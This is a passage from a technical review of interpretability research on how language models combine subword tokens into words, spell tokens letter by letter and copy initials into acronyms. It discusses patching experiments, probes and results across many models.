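| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | The embedding at the last position |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | Everything that attention can read at the first position |

If two runs share the last piece, they start with identical vectors at the last position. Any later difference there must come from the first piece, through attention. If they share the first piece instead, the causal mask keeps that piece's vectors identical at every layer. The first piece then provides the same information to attention in both runs, so the difference between success and failure must come from the last piece and how the model processes it.

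The researchers patched one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed. This restoration score uses similarity to the successful run's whole word, such as "poor", instead of the logit difference.

For pairs with the same last piece, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful run scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. Three heads accounted for most of this effect. Patching head 1.27 alone closed 17% of the gap, patching heads 1.24 and 1.28 together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%. Nearly all of the effect came from the value vectors, which hold the information a head takes from the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or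 attention patterns changed almost nothing, so attention to the wrong position does not explain the failed splits.

For pairs with the same first piece, patching the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, as expected from the design. Patching the layer 1 MLP's output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

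The 53% alone doesn't establish the second half of that conclusion, because an MLP that merely re-encoded "lder", without combining it with anything, would also carry useful information into the "fo" + "od" run. Better evidence comes from the pairs with the same last piece, where MLP outputs can differ only because of the first piece. Patching a single MLP in these pairs closed at most 28% of the gap, with the peak in layer 2. The MLPs' output therefore depends on both pieces, though the effect is smaller and more spread out than one would expect from the 53%.

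One control supports the role of attention. Busigin and Pinter patched in the layer 1 attention output from an unrelated word to check that the patch carries information about a particular word. This closed 8% of the gap, compared with 53% for the real patch. It also barely changed the model's next-token predictions, while the real patch raised their agreement with the whole-word run from 3.5% to 27.6%.

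The other control checked whether layer 1 attention does the same for any two neighbouring tokens. Busigin and Pinter ran the same patch on ordinary two-word sequences with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Ordinary pairs have no whole-word version to compare with, so they scored both kinds of sequence against the layer 30 vector at the final position of the successful or source run. The patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs. Layer 1 attention carries information in both cases, but has about eight times the effect when the tokens form one word.

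The same order of events can appear when whole words form a unit. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes one prompt about a hot dog in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Attention in layer 0 copies information from "hot" to the position of "dog", and the MLP in layer 4 is the first to produce food-related tokens such as "fried". Replacing the vector at "dog" in layer 2 with one from a "cold dog" prompt made the model continue with "panting heavily". Replacing the vector at "hot" made no difference, because the vector at "dog" already contained the information.

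### Lookup or gradual composition?

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP does not look words up. The output of the three main attention heads is only weakly similar to the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. When the researchers multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at the last position by factors from 0 to 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump.

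That argument is weak because the researchers scaled the MLP's output after the MLP had computed it. Adding increasing amounts of a vector that the MLP had retrieved from memory would also have a gradually growing effect. To distinguish the two accounts, they would need to vary the MLP's input and check whether its output changes smoothly or switches from one word to another. The score of 0.78 without the MLP does show that other components contribute much of the result, although zero ablation can itself cause damage.

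The two groups also report different depths for Llama 2 7B. Kaplan and colleagues could read split words best at layer 15 when using the embedding table, and could decode naturally split words best at layers 5 to 7. Busigin and Pinter closed 80% of the gap by patching the whole residual stream at the last position after layer 2. These figures measure different things. Reading with the embedding table requires the finished word to be visible at that layer, while patching requires only that the necessary information has arrived, since the remaining layers can still process it. The model seems to combine the pieces by about layer 2, while the resulting vector keeps changing for many layers.

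By layer 2, the residual stream also indicates whether joining will succeed. Busigin and Pinter averaged the vectors for the best fifth of splits and for the worst fifth, and used the direction between the two averages as a probe. For isolated words, it ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time. A probe trained on words in Wikipedia sentences did so 97% of the time. Both tests left out the middle three fifths of splits, where success is harder to judge.

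### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter found that joining takes more layers when a word has more pieces, which puts the first piece further from the last position. They split words into as many as six pieces and used pairs that differ only in the first piece. Llama 2 7B reached the 80% mark by layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. Distance matters as well as the number of pieces, since the model reached the mark by layer 3 when only the middle piece of three differed.

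The positions between the first and last pieces also help pass information along. The researchers tested this by replacing the vectors at these middle positions in a successful run with those from the failed run. Both runs have the same tokens there, so any damage at the last position must come from changes to information that the middle positions had picked up from the first piece. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about a layer later than the one before it, as in a relay. Replacing all of them at once reduced canonicity by at most 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. In five-piece words, the joint effect was 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, so the other middle positions partly compensate when one fails. Even when all the middle positions carry the wrong information, most of the information about the word still reaches the last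 position, presumably because it can also attend to the first piece directly.

### Depth across twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on twelve models from eight families. In every model, attention read the first piece over several consecutive layers, and the MLPs' contribution peaked during those layers or just after them. The number of layers this took varied widely with how each model encodes position. For seven of the models, the table shows the layer by which patching the last position closed 80% of the gap.

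| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

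Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Learned encoding, as in GPT-2, adds a separate vector for each absolute position, so the model has to compute distances from these vectors. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this is why a rotary head can pick out the previous token straight away, while models with learned positions need several layers, though they haven't tested this explanation.

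The pattern holds in all twelve models, and size, training data and tokenizer don't explain it. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training set, but GPT-J needs one layer to join word pieces and GPT-Neo needs five. However, these two models also differ in size, and no two of the twelve models differ only in position encoding.

Kamoda and colleagues found that a head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small can already match "iens" with " sap". In GPT-2 Large and XL, however, patching the last position after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. If GPT-2 Small behaves similarly, its first layer matches the pieces of a word long before the model finishes joining them.

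### Words with no single-token form

To measure canonicity, Busigin and Pinter compared each split word with a run of the same word as a single token. This made their experiments clean, but they had to exclude every word that the tokenizer always splits. Those are the rare words, technical terms and names for which joining matters most. Each word in their study had a single token that appeared many times in training, so the model had already learned a vector that the joined pieces could match. The model may process words without such a vector differently.

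The evidence on naturally split words comes mostly from decoding. It includes the Patchscopes results from Llama 2 7B and a study of fourteen languages, *Defragmenting Language Models*, by Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026). They wanted to add new tokens for languages that tokenizers cut into too many pieces. In their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Odia needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. They used Patchscopes on every piece of a word and found that models often build the word up from the left. With "Layla", split into "L" + "ay" + "la", they could decode "Lay" at the second piece after the first layer, and the full name at the last piece in the fifth layer.

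This fits the idea that middle positions do some of the joining. In "Layla", the second position held a partial word, not just a copy of the first piece. Still, decoding "Lay" there doesn't show that the last position uses it. An experiment could test this by corrupting the middle positions of naturally split words and measuring the effect on the model's answers instead of canonicity.

### Recovering words from single characters

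Joining word pieces is hardest when every character is its own token. Models trained on ordinary tokens almost never receive text in that form, yet some handle it well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks with the input split into characters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B Instruct 62.0%. Models without instruction tuning often responded with misspelled text such as "haviin", even when they had recognized the topic of the question.

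Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the missing words inside such models. At each layer, they compared the vector at every character with the input embeddings and kept the five closest tokens. The recovery score is the share of the text's normal tokens that appear anywhere among these candidates:

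$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens that the tokenizer would normally produce and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the set of candidates at layer $\ell$. The score counts a token even if it appears at the wrong place in the text. A stricter version, which counts a token only if it appears at the characters it covers, gave slightly lower scores and the same pattern across layers.

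The table shows results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Gemma-2-9B recovers nearly all the words in its early layers and loses little accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B recovers only about a quarter of them in its early layers, though recovery jumps again in the middle to late layers, and it loses far more accuracy. This suggests that words have to form early to be useful. Larger Qwen and Gemma models also recover more words early and lose less accuracy than smaller models in the same family, which supports this interpretation.

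Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B don't fit a simple link between recovery and accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest peak recovery score but loses the least accuracy, while Mistral 7B has similar recovery and loses 58.4 points. Either recovery is only part of what makes a model robust, or comparing vectors with the input embeddings misses words that some models represent in another form.

To test whether models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. At each character of a word $t$, they subtracted the part of the vector $h$ that points in the direction of that word's output embedding, $w_t$:

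$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t\rangle\, w_t$$

The removal ran from a chosen layer through the last. Starting early reduced accuracy substantially, while starting late had little effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, removal from the early layers greatly reduced accuracy even though few words were recoverable there, and removal after the second jump barely changed it. The words that appear late seem to play little part in answering the question.

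Yang and colleagues detect words with the input embeddings but remove directions taken from the output embeddings. The Gemma models use the same table for both, so the removed direction is the one used to detect the word. Qwen2.5-7B has separate tables, so the removed direction may not be the one in which they found the word. In that case, the damage shows that the output direction matters, but not that the recovered word does. Removing an unrelated word's direction would also show how much of the damage is specific to the correct word.

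In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking characters from attending to others in the same word, while leaving attention between words intact. Accuracy fell greatly when they applied the block from the early layers onwards, and much less when they applied it only from later layers. Applying it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models.

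They also blocked attention within the word "France" in a character-by-character version of "What is the capital of France?" The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with capital cities, so the block had left the rest of the question intact but removed most of the information about which country the letters spelled.

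## How models spell out a word letter by letter

Spelling turns one token into several letters, the reverse of detokenization, which combines several tokens into one word-level vector. Some of the letters can be read from the token's embedding before any layer runs, so what the layers still have to work out depends on how much of the spelling the embedding contains.

### Letters in the embedding

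Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe, a small letter-by-letter language model, to spell a token from its embedding alone. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of GPT-2 Medium's test tokens perfectly, and none when they gave it random vectors instead of embeddings. Some successes depended on related words in the training set, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When they removed similar tokens and other forms of the same word from that set, the score fell to 16.5%.

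Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested an easier task, judging whether a token contains a given letter. They trained one classifier per letter and reported an average F1 score of 93.7 for GPT-J, compared with 48.4 for random embeddings. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of letters found, and chance here is about 50.) The average looks too high, because their scores for individual vowels are between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano noticed that the reported averages match the results for the letter "z" alone. When they repeated the test over the whole alphabet, GPT-J's accuracy was 88.0%. Longer tokens contain more letters, so the classifier could use length as a clue. When they prevented this, accuracy fell to the 84.0% reported earlier.

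Kaushal and Mahowald also found that a letter's position in a token made little difference to how well the classifier detected it. The classifier detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, and it still beat chance on letters ten or more places into a token. However, detecting that "table" contains an "l" doesn't reveal where the "l" goes, and a model needs the order of the letters to spell the word.

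There is evidence that GPT-J uses the first-letter information in its token embeddings. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, a research post, reports that linear probes can read letters from the embeddings and that changing the embeddings affects GPT-J's behaviour. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that linear probes yield 26 directions, one per letter, and that the direction closest to a token's embedding gives the right first letter 98% of the time. Subtracting a suitably scaled copy of that direction from the embedding reliably makes GPT-J name a different first letter.

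### Where the letters come from

Sato and Sasano looked for the clues that let a model infer letters from tokens. They trained small models on altered text and with altered tokenizers, then probed the embeddings.

One clue to a word's spelling is that English restricts which letters can follow each other. For example, "ck" rarely begins a word but often follows a short vowel. Sato and Sasano tested this by cutting every word into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent" + "erp" + "ris" + "e". The probe was right 80.3% of the time for pieces from inside words, but only 50.1% of the time, which is chance, for pieces at the start. They attribute this difference to the first piece having no earlier piece to constrain it. That explanation is incomplete, because the first piece constrains the one after it, and a model could learn from that too.

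With BPE tokens of the same length, the probe scored 75.3% at the start of a word, and Sato and Sasano attribute the improvement to merge rules. To check the random-letter result described earlier, they repeated the test with a tokenizer whose merge rules they had set themselves, and the probe scored 62.4%. The score fell to 50.1% when they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which destroyed the patterns left by the rules.

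Words that look alike tend to have related meanings or grammatical roles. To remove this clue, Sato and Sasano gave every token a fixed random spelling. The grammar and meaning of each sentence stayed the same, but "slip" and "slide" no longer began alike. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8%. Grammar explains part of the drop, since most adverbs end in "ly" and most plurals in "s". Removing such endings from the training text lowered accuracy by three to four points. In a similar test, Kaushal and Mahowald gave a classifier only a token's predicted part of speech and whether it belonged to a name. It scored 61.2, compared with 49.7 for a control, and did best on letters such as "s" and "y".

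Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models also learn letters from the many ways a tokenizer can split the same word. In GPT-J, for example, "dictionary" can become "d" + "ictionary", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d" + "icion" + "ary". They estimated that a long word, with all its variants and misspellings, has more than 200 tokenizations. A model could memorise how these relate, but learning the letters would cover all of them. As a test, they trained simple word embeddings on text with a share of the words split at random. Splitting 5% of the words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0. Splitting half the words lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared too rarely in their small training set.

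### Gradual learning and sudden success

Sato and Sasano's probes improved steadily during training, from 61.4% at the first saved checkpoint to 66.7% at the last. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues, 2025) measured what models could do with letters and found that this ability improved much more abruptly.

In one study, small transformers were trained from scratch on 19 text-editing tasks, 12 of which depended on individual letters, such as deleting every "r" from a sentence. The vocabulary consisted of single characters and random strings of equal length, with each string stored as one token. A string that lost a letter was no longer in the vocabulary, so it appeared in the answer as separate characters. Other tasks had separate characters in the input and whole tokens in the answer. The models could learn how tokens were spelled only from examples that paired tokens with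 characters in one of these two ways. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for much of training and then rose steeply. The table shows when the rise began for four-letter tokens.

| Model width | Parameters | Vocabulary of 8,192 | Vocabulary of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | Not within 750,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 45 million | 180,000 steps | 260,000 steps |
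| 2,048 | 150 million | 81,000 steps | 110,000 steps |

Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added. The model learns links between tokens and letters a few at a time. Once there are enough links to connect most of the network, it begins to generalise. This predicts that the starting step grows as

$$t \propto \sqrt{|V|\,K}$$

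where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $K$ the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the rise by a factor of about 1.41. In the table the factors are 1.44 and 1.36. The agreement is good, though other mechanisms could produce the same scaling.

The deeper cause, they argue, is that people rarely write about the letters in a word because readers can already see them. They express this as near-zero mutual information between a word's context and its spelling, which can't be strictly true. A word determines its spelling, so a context that helps predict the word also helps predict its letters. The problem is instead that ordinary text lacks examples of a token next to its own letters.

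The gradual and abrupt results are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Probe scores reflect partial information, while Cosma and colleagues counted an answer only if a whole 16-word sentence was right. If errors are independent, a model that handles each word correctly 70% of the time would get about 0.3% of such sentences right, and one that manages 90% would get about 19%, so steady progress can look sudden. Cosma and colleagues reply that earlier work on percolation found the same turning points with smoother measures. Their random strings also lacked the clues from meaning, grammar and spelling patterns that Sato and Sasano identified. But real text was no easier, and the 10-million-parameter model never learned the letter tasks when they used Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers.

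Giving models spelling information directly has had mixed results. Itzhak and Levy started RoBERTa-Large, a model that fills in missing words, with embeddings already trained to encode spelling. After 1,000 training steps, its loss was within 0.01 of that of a model started the usual way. A later paper, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), reports that adding letter-level structure to embeddings consistently improved performance across model sizes and standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

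### Four models spell single tokens

Hiraoka and Inui studied how fully trained models use this knowledge to spell out a whole word. They tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B, after finding that models of around 3 billion parameters spelled too poorly to analyse. From each vocabulary they took every lowercase token of at least five letters that begins a word. The number of tokens ranged from 6,130 for Amber to 47,833 for Gemma. Some are fragments, such as "immedi", so spelling can't always depend on the model having seen the string as a word.

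Each prompt gave three worked examples ("hello", "world" and "orange") and then a token to spell. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right, with none missing or added. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly and Amber 58.86%. These figures come from different word lists, so they show a large gap but don't rank the models exactly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy declined for later letters but stayed above 70% through the fifth. Longer tokens were not much harder to spell completely than shorter ones.

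Hiraoka and Inui then trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters, using only the token's embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter, and faster for the probe than for the model's spelling. So by the fourth or fifth letter, a model was writing letters that the probe could not find in the embedding. For Amber, the probe did much worse even on the first letter, although Amber usually wrote that letter correctly.

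These probes were small neural networks, because linear probes had failed to extract letters. That failure conflicts with the linear result for GPT-J's first letters and with *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), which used linear probes to read first and last letters in all 16 models it tested, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The last-letter probe was on average 31 points more accurate than the best guess from facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains. About 73% of that advantage was already in the embedding. The paper's word list may explain part of the disagreement. It included words that tokenizers split, and the last piece of a split word can recur in training, so the probe may sometimes have recognised a familiar piece such as "ing" instead of reading its letters.

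### A fall, a recovery and a breakthrough

Hiraoka and Inui next trained a new probe for every layer, this time at the position where the model predicts the next letter instead of on the embedding. To predict the "k" in "token", for example, they used the vector at the final "o" in "token : t o".

In Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Qwen, the early layers revealed the next letter fairly often, the middle layers less often and the later layers almost always. Hiraoka and Inui averaged accuracy over the second to fifth letters and called the layer with the largest jump the breakthrough layer. In Llama 3 8B, it lies at a relative depth of about 0.45. Amber also improved in its later layers, but less sharply. Accuracy kept rising after the breakthrough, especially in the last two layers. Separating letters with slashes instead of spaces left the breakthrough at about the same depth.

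They then looked for MLP neurons that contribute to the correct letter. For a neuron whose normal value on a prompt is $\bar w$, they computed

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the correct letter when the neuron has the value in brackets, and $m$ is 20. The sum estimates how much this probability rises as the neuron goes from zero to its normal value. They kept a neuron if it ranked in the top 1% for at least 750 of 1,000 tokens. Among the neurons they kept, those for the first letter were most common around the middle of the network, roughly where the breakthrough occurs, and those for later letters were most common near the end.

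In Llama 3 8B, removing the 100 most influential neurons for the first or second letter reduced accuracy only modestly, while removing those for the third letter or beyond reduced it more. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the model relies on general features for the opening letters and on context for the rest. Their selection rule limits what this can show about spelling knowledge, because a neuron that matters for three quarters of all tokens can't be storing the spelling of any one of them. It more likely supports the task in general, for example by raising the scores of single letters. They also compared the results only with the intact model, so it isn't clear how much harm removing 100 random neurons would do.

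Finally, they measured the attention that the word being spelled received from itself, the colon and the letters written so far, averaged across all heads in each layer. This average peaked at the breakthrough layer in Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Qwen, but at a different layer in Amber.

### Looking back, then writing

Together these results suggest that models spell in three stages. The early layers register the last letter written and the format of the task. Around the middle of the network, attention heads move information about the target word to the current position. The later layers turn that information into the next letter. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that by then the model may behave like a character-level language model. They also argue that spelling is a learned, task-specific routine, which would explain why a model can spell out "language" in order yet fail to name the letter at a given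 place in it.

Hiraoka and Inui's layer probe reads a position after the earlier letters, so it can exploit common letter sequences. After "p l a n", the next letter is probably "e", "t" or "k", whatever the model has retrieved about the target word. They tested each probe on tokens it hadn't seen, but it could still learn which letters usually follow others. A probe that saw only the written letters would show how much of the accuracy comes from this source. The problem could affect the early peak most. The high accuracy at the end is more reliable but less informative, because a model that writes the correct letter must have it available in its last layer. The probe adds information by showing where accuracy jumps and how sharply.

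Acharya and colleagues avoided the problem by using prompts in which no letters had been written, such as

"The last letter of the word "cat" is"

They found a similar pattern at the end of the prompt, where the last letter was readable at about 10% depth, then less so, then more so again in the second half of the network. Letter sequences therefore can't fully explain the two peaks. The early peak was about the same height in every model, while the later rise was much greater in larger ones. This may be related to small models failing in Hiraoka and Inui's first trials, although naming a word's last letter isn't the same as spelling the word.

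Acharya and colleagues could also test whether the later layers only pass on what the word's vector contains, by comparing the end of the question with the word itself. They probed the word in a sentence that didn't ask about letters. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter scored 31 points above the baseline at the word and 26 at the end of the question. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it scored 34 points above the baseline at the word and 43 at the end of the question. Larger models must therefore do more than copy a letter that a linear probe could already read from the word. They might compute the letter, combine information from several tokens, or convert existing information into a form that is easier to probe, but the probe can't distinguish these possibilities.

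The later layers mostly contain the specific letter that the prompt requires. When the prompt contained a different question about the same word's letters, about 70% of the effect on the last letter disappeared. If a model worked out a word's letters at the word itself, placing the question before the word should make the letters easier to read there. In a test planned in advance, this placement had no more effect than an unrelated change of wording. This suggests that the model selects letters at the position where they are needed, although a linear probe could miss preparation that takes a different form.

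The other reason for caution is that the attention result is a correlation. An average over all heads can hide a single head responsible for the spelling, and it can peak in a layer whose heads attend to the word without contributing to the answer. The average also includes the word's attention to itself, which can't carry information to later positions. The agreement in three of the four models is suggestive, but Amber can spell without it, though less well.

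### The experiment that would settle it

Activation patching could test the account directly. Suppose "plane" and "plant" are both single tokens, and the two prompts are

"plane : p l a n"

"plant : p l a n"

The letters already written are the same, so only the word at the start can tell the model whether to write "e" or "t". A researcher could run the "plant" prompt and insert vectors from the "plane" prompt as follows:

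1. Patch the position of the word, one layer at a time. In the early layers this should change the answer from "t" to "e". It should stop working once the later positions have read what they need.
2. Patch the position of the last "n" in the same way. This should start to work at the layer where the information arrives, which the account places near the breakthrough.
3. Patch the outputs of single heads at the last "n" to find the ones that bring the information there.

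The researcher could then test what information those heads pass on by recording their outputs when the model has written only "p l" of "plane" and inserting them at the last "n" of "plant : p l a n". If the outputs encode the next letter, the model should become more likely to predict "a", which follows "p l" in "plane". If they encode the identity of the word, later layers should combine it with the four letters already written and predict "e".

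No published experiment appears to trace how a model spells a whole word letter by letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) comes closest, with prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T". It used a fast approximation to patching on a sample prompt in Gemma 2 2B, and found that first-letter information moved from the word to the prediction position around layer 18 of 26. After that layer, ablating features at the word's position would have no effect on the answer.

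This supports a late transfer and weakens the case that the early peak matters. A probe may find a letter at the prediction position in the first few layers, but if Gemma relied on that early copy, changing the word's vector in layer 10 shouldn't affect the answer. But the evidence comes from one prompt and covers only the first letter, which is the easiest to read from an embedding. It also doesn't show whether the heads carry the letter or the word.

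The attention heads that move letter information may be hard to isolate. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) patched models that were counting letters and found no heads that specialise in this. García-Carrasco and colleagues, however, identified individual heads that do it for acronyms.

### Training letters to be separable

Researchers can train a model to store letters in known places instead of searching for them in a finished model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* with T5-small, which has one network for reading text and another for writing it. In the 512-number vector after the reading network's first layer, they reserved 16 blocks of 16 numbers, one for each of a token's first 16 letters, in order.

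Reserving the space doesn't make the model use it, so they added a training task based on swaps. Suppose the model has to reverse strings:

1. It reads "def", and the researchers save the block for the first letter, "d".
2. It reads "abc", whose correct reversal is "cba".
3. They overwrite the block for the third letter, "c", with the saved block for "d".
4. The target answer is now "dba", the reversal of "abd".

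The model can give this answer consistently only if the block contains the letter and the rest of the vector doesn't contradict it. The training loss adds the error on these swapped examples to the error on ordinary ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{swapped}}$$

Both weights were 1. Because a first letter can replace a third, the model has to store "d" the same way wherever it occurs, which is why Huang and colleagues call their swaps "type-level". The method in effect uses activation patching as a training signal instead of a test.

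The swaps improved accuracy on all six of their tasks, though by very different amounts.

| Task | Ordinary training | With swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 49.3% | 59.7% |
| Moving a decimal point to convert units | 86.8% | 95.0% |
| Unscrambling a word | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Correcting a misspelled word | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| Correcting a word when the right answer depends on context | 36.6% | 46.6% |
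| Finding a hidden word from a paraphrased definition, with overlapping words | 64.1% | 64.8% |

The gains were largest on tokens that had not appeared in training. Accuracy at unscrambling them rose from 2.9% to 72.6%, and at reversing them from 0.25% to 28.0%. Huang and colleagues supplied the spelling of these tokens, so the model did not work it out itself. They averaged the blocks for each letter across the training tokens and wrote those averages into the right places. The result shows that the rest of the network can use a letter placed in a block, even in combinations it has never processed, as causal separability requires.

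When Huang and colleagues plotted the blocks in two dimensions, blocks for the same letter clustered together, wherever the letter appeared in its token. The same locations in the ordinarily trained model had no such clusters. That model may still hold letters elsewhere or in a more entangled form, and the comparison reveals little about how Llama 3 8B spells. Despite its clusters, the model trained with swaps reversed only 59.7% of the strings, compared with 99.8% for a version of T5-small that read and wrote single characters.

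## The attention heads that copy initials into an acronym

An acronym takes each letter from a different word, so researchers can change the source of one letter without changing the rest of the prompt. This makes a letter's route through the network easier to trace than in spelling, where every letter comes from the same word. García-Carrasco and colleagues used three-letter acronyms to identify eight attention heads in GPT-2 Small, four of which copy initials into the acronym. Their work is still the clearest account of letter prediction at the level of single heads. It is also an early result, and GPT-2 Small has only 117 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as Llama 3 8B.

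### Eight hundred made-up acronyms

The researchers wanted acronyms that GPT-2 couldn't have memorised, as it might have memorised "CPU". They started with 6,775 common English nouns and kept the 381 that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, the first containing only the initial and the space before it. They also kept only letter combinations that GPT-2 reads as three separate tokens, because it stores common strings such as "ABC" as one. Random combinations gave them 800 prompts, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ". Every prompt has the same layout:

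"The" + " C" + "ane" + " K" + "nee" + " L" + "ender" + " (" + "C" + "K" + "L"

Each word is split into two tokens, an initial and a remainder, and the acronym's letters follow the bracket. The model predicts the final "L" at the position of "K", so information about that letter has to move forward four positions from " L". The distance is five positions for the second letter and six for the first, from " C" to the bracket. A head that always attends the same distance back therefore could not copy all three letters correctly.

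To score the model, García-Carrasco and colleagues compared the correct letter $a_i$ with the highest-scoring wrong capital:

$$\mathrm{LD}_i = \mathrm{logit}(a_i) - \max_{l \neq a_i} \mathrm{logit}(l)$$

The correct letter's logit was on average 2.22 higher than that of the most likely incorrect letter, across all prompts and all three letters. A difference of that size makes the correct letter about nine times as probable.

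They then patched activations from corrupted prompts into the normal runs and recorded how far the logit difference fell. The corrupted prompts changed the current word, the earlier words or the letters already written.

### From the initial to the prediction position

Changing "Lender" to "Tandem" shows where the model holds the letter itself. In the early layers, overwriting the residual stream at the third word's initial reduced the logit difference by as much as 5, more than twice its average. Overwriting it at "K", the position that predicts the next letter, had little effect in those layers. The information about the letter stays at the third word's initial for the first two thirds of the network and starts to reach "K" at layer 8.

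Patching single heads identified four that matter for all three letters: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. Head 8.11 attends mainly to the correct initial, so when the model is about to write "L", it attends from "K" to " L". The other three also attend more to the correct initial than to the other two, but less cleanly. Heads 9.9 and 10.10 also attend strongly to the end of the previous word, here "nee". García-Carrasco and colleagues call these four heads "letter mover heads".

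They also examined the heads' OV weights, as Wang and colleagues had done for the name mover heads, this time using the embedding of every capital letter, with and without a space before it. A head that copies letters should give each letter its highest score when it attends to that same letter, which produces a diagonal line in a grid of inputs against outputs. For the four heads together, the diagonal was clear when the input letter had a space before it, as the initials do in the prompts, so the heads turn " C" into "C".

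For head 8.11 alone, however, the diagonal was faint, even though this head has the largest effect on the answer. This may be because the calculation used raw embeddings. In a real run, head 8.11 reads a vector that eight earlier layers have already added to, and it may depend on something they added. The head's behaviour is clearer in real runs, where the more attention it gave to the correct initial, the more its output raised that letter's score.

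### Finding the next word

A letter mover head has to attend to the right initial out of three. The other two corruptions trace the information that determines which initial it attends to.

When García-Carrasco and colleagues changed the earlier words, so that the prompt read "The Ego Icy Lender (CK", the effects were much smaller and more spread out. The first letter wasn't affected, because it has no earlier words. For the third letter, information about the second word's initial moves to the third word's initial in layers 1 and 2, and to the prediction position from layer 5 on.

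Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 contribute most to the first of these moves. They resemble previous-token heads, which copy information from each position to the next, but their attention is less precise. This may help, because the previous initial is two positions back. Head 5.8 then carries the information to the prediction position, along with the letter mover heads 8.11 and 10.10, which therefore have a second role.

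Changing the letters already written from "(CK" to "(BJ" had a larger effect than changing the earlier words, and the effect appeared in every layer at the position of the last letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the model can identify which initial came last either directly from the "K" in the acronym or from the word "Knee" through a chain of heads. The direct route is easier and matters more.

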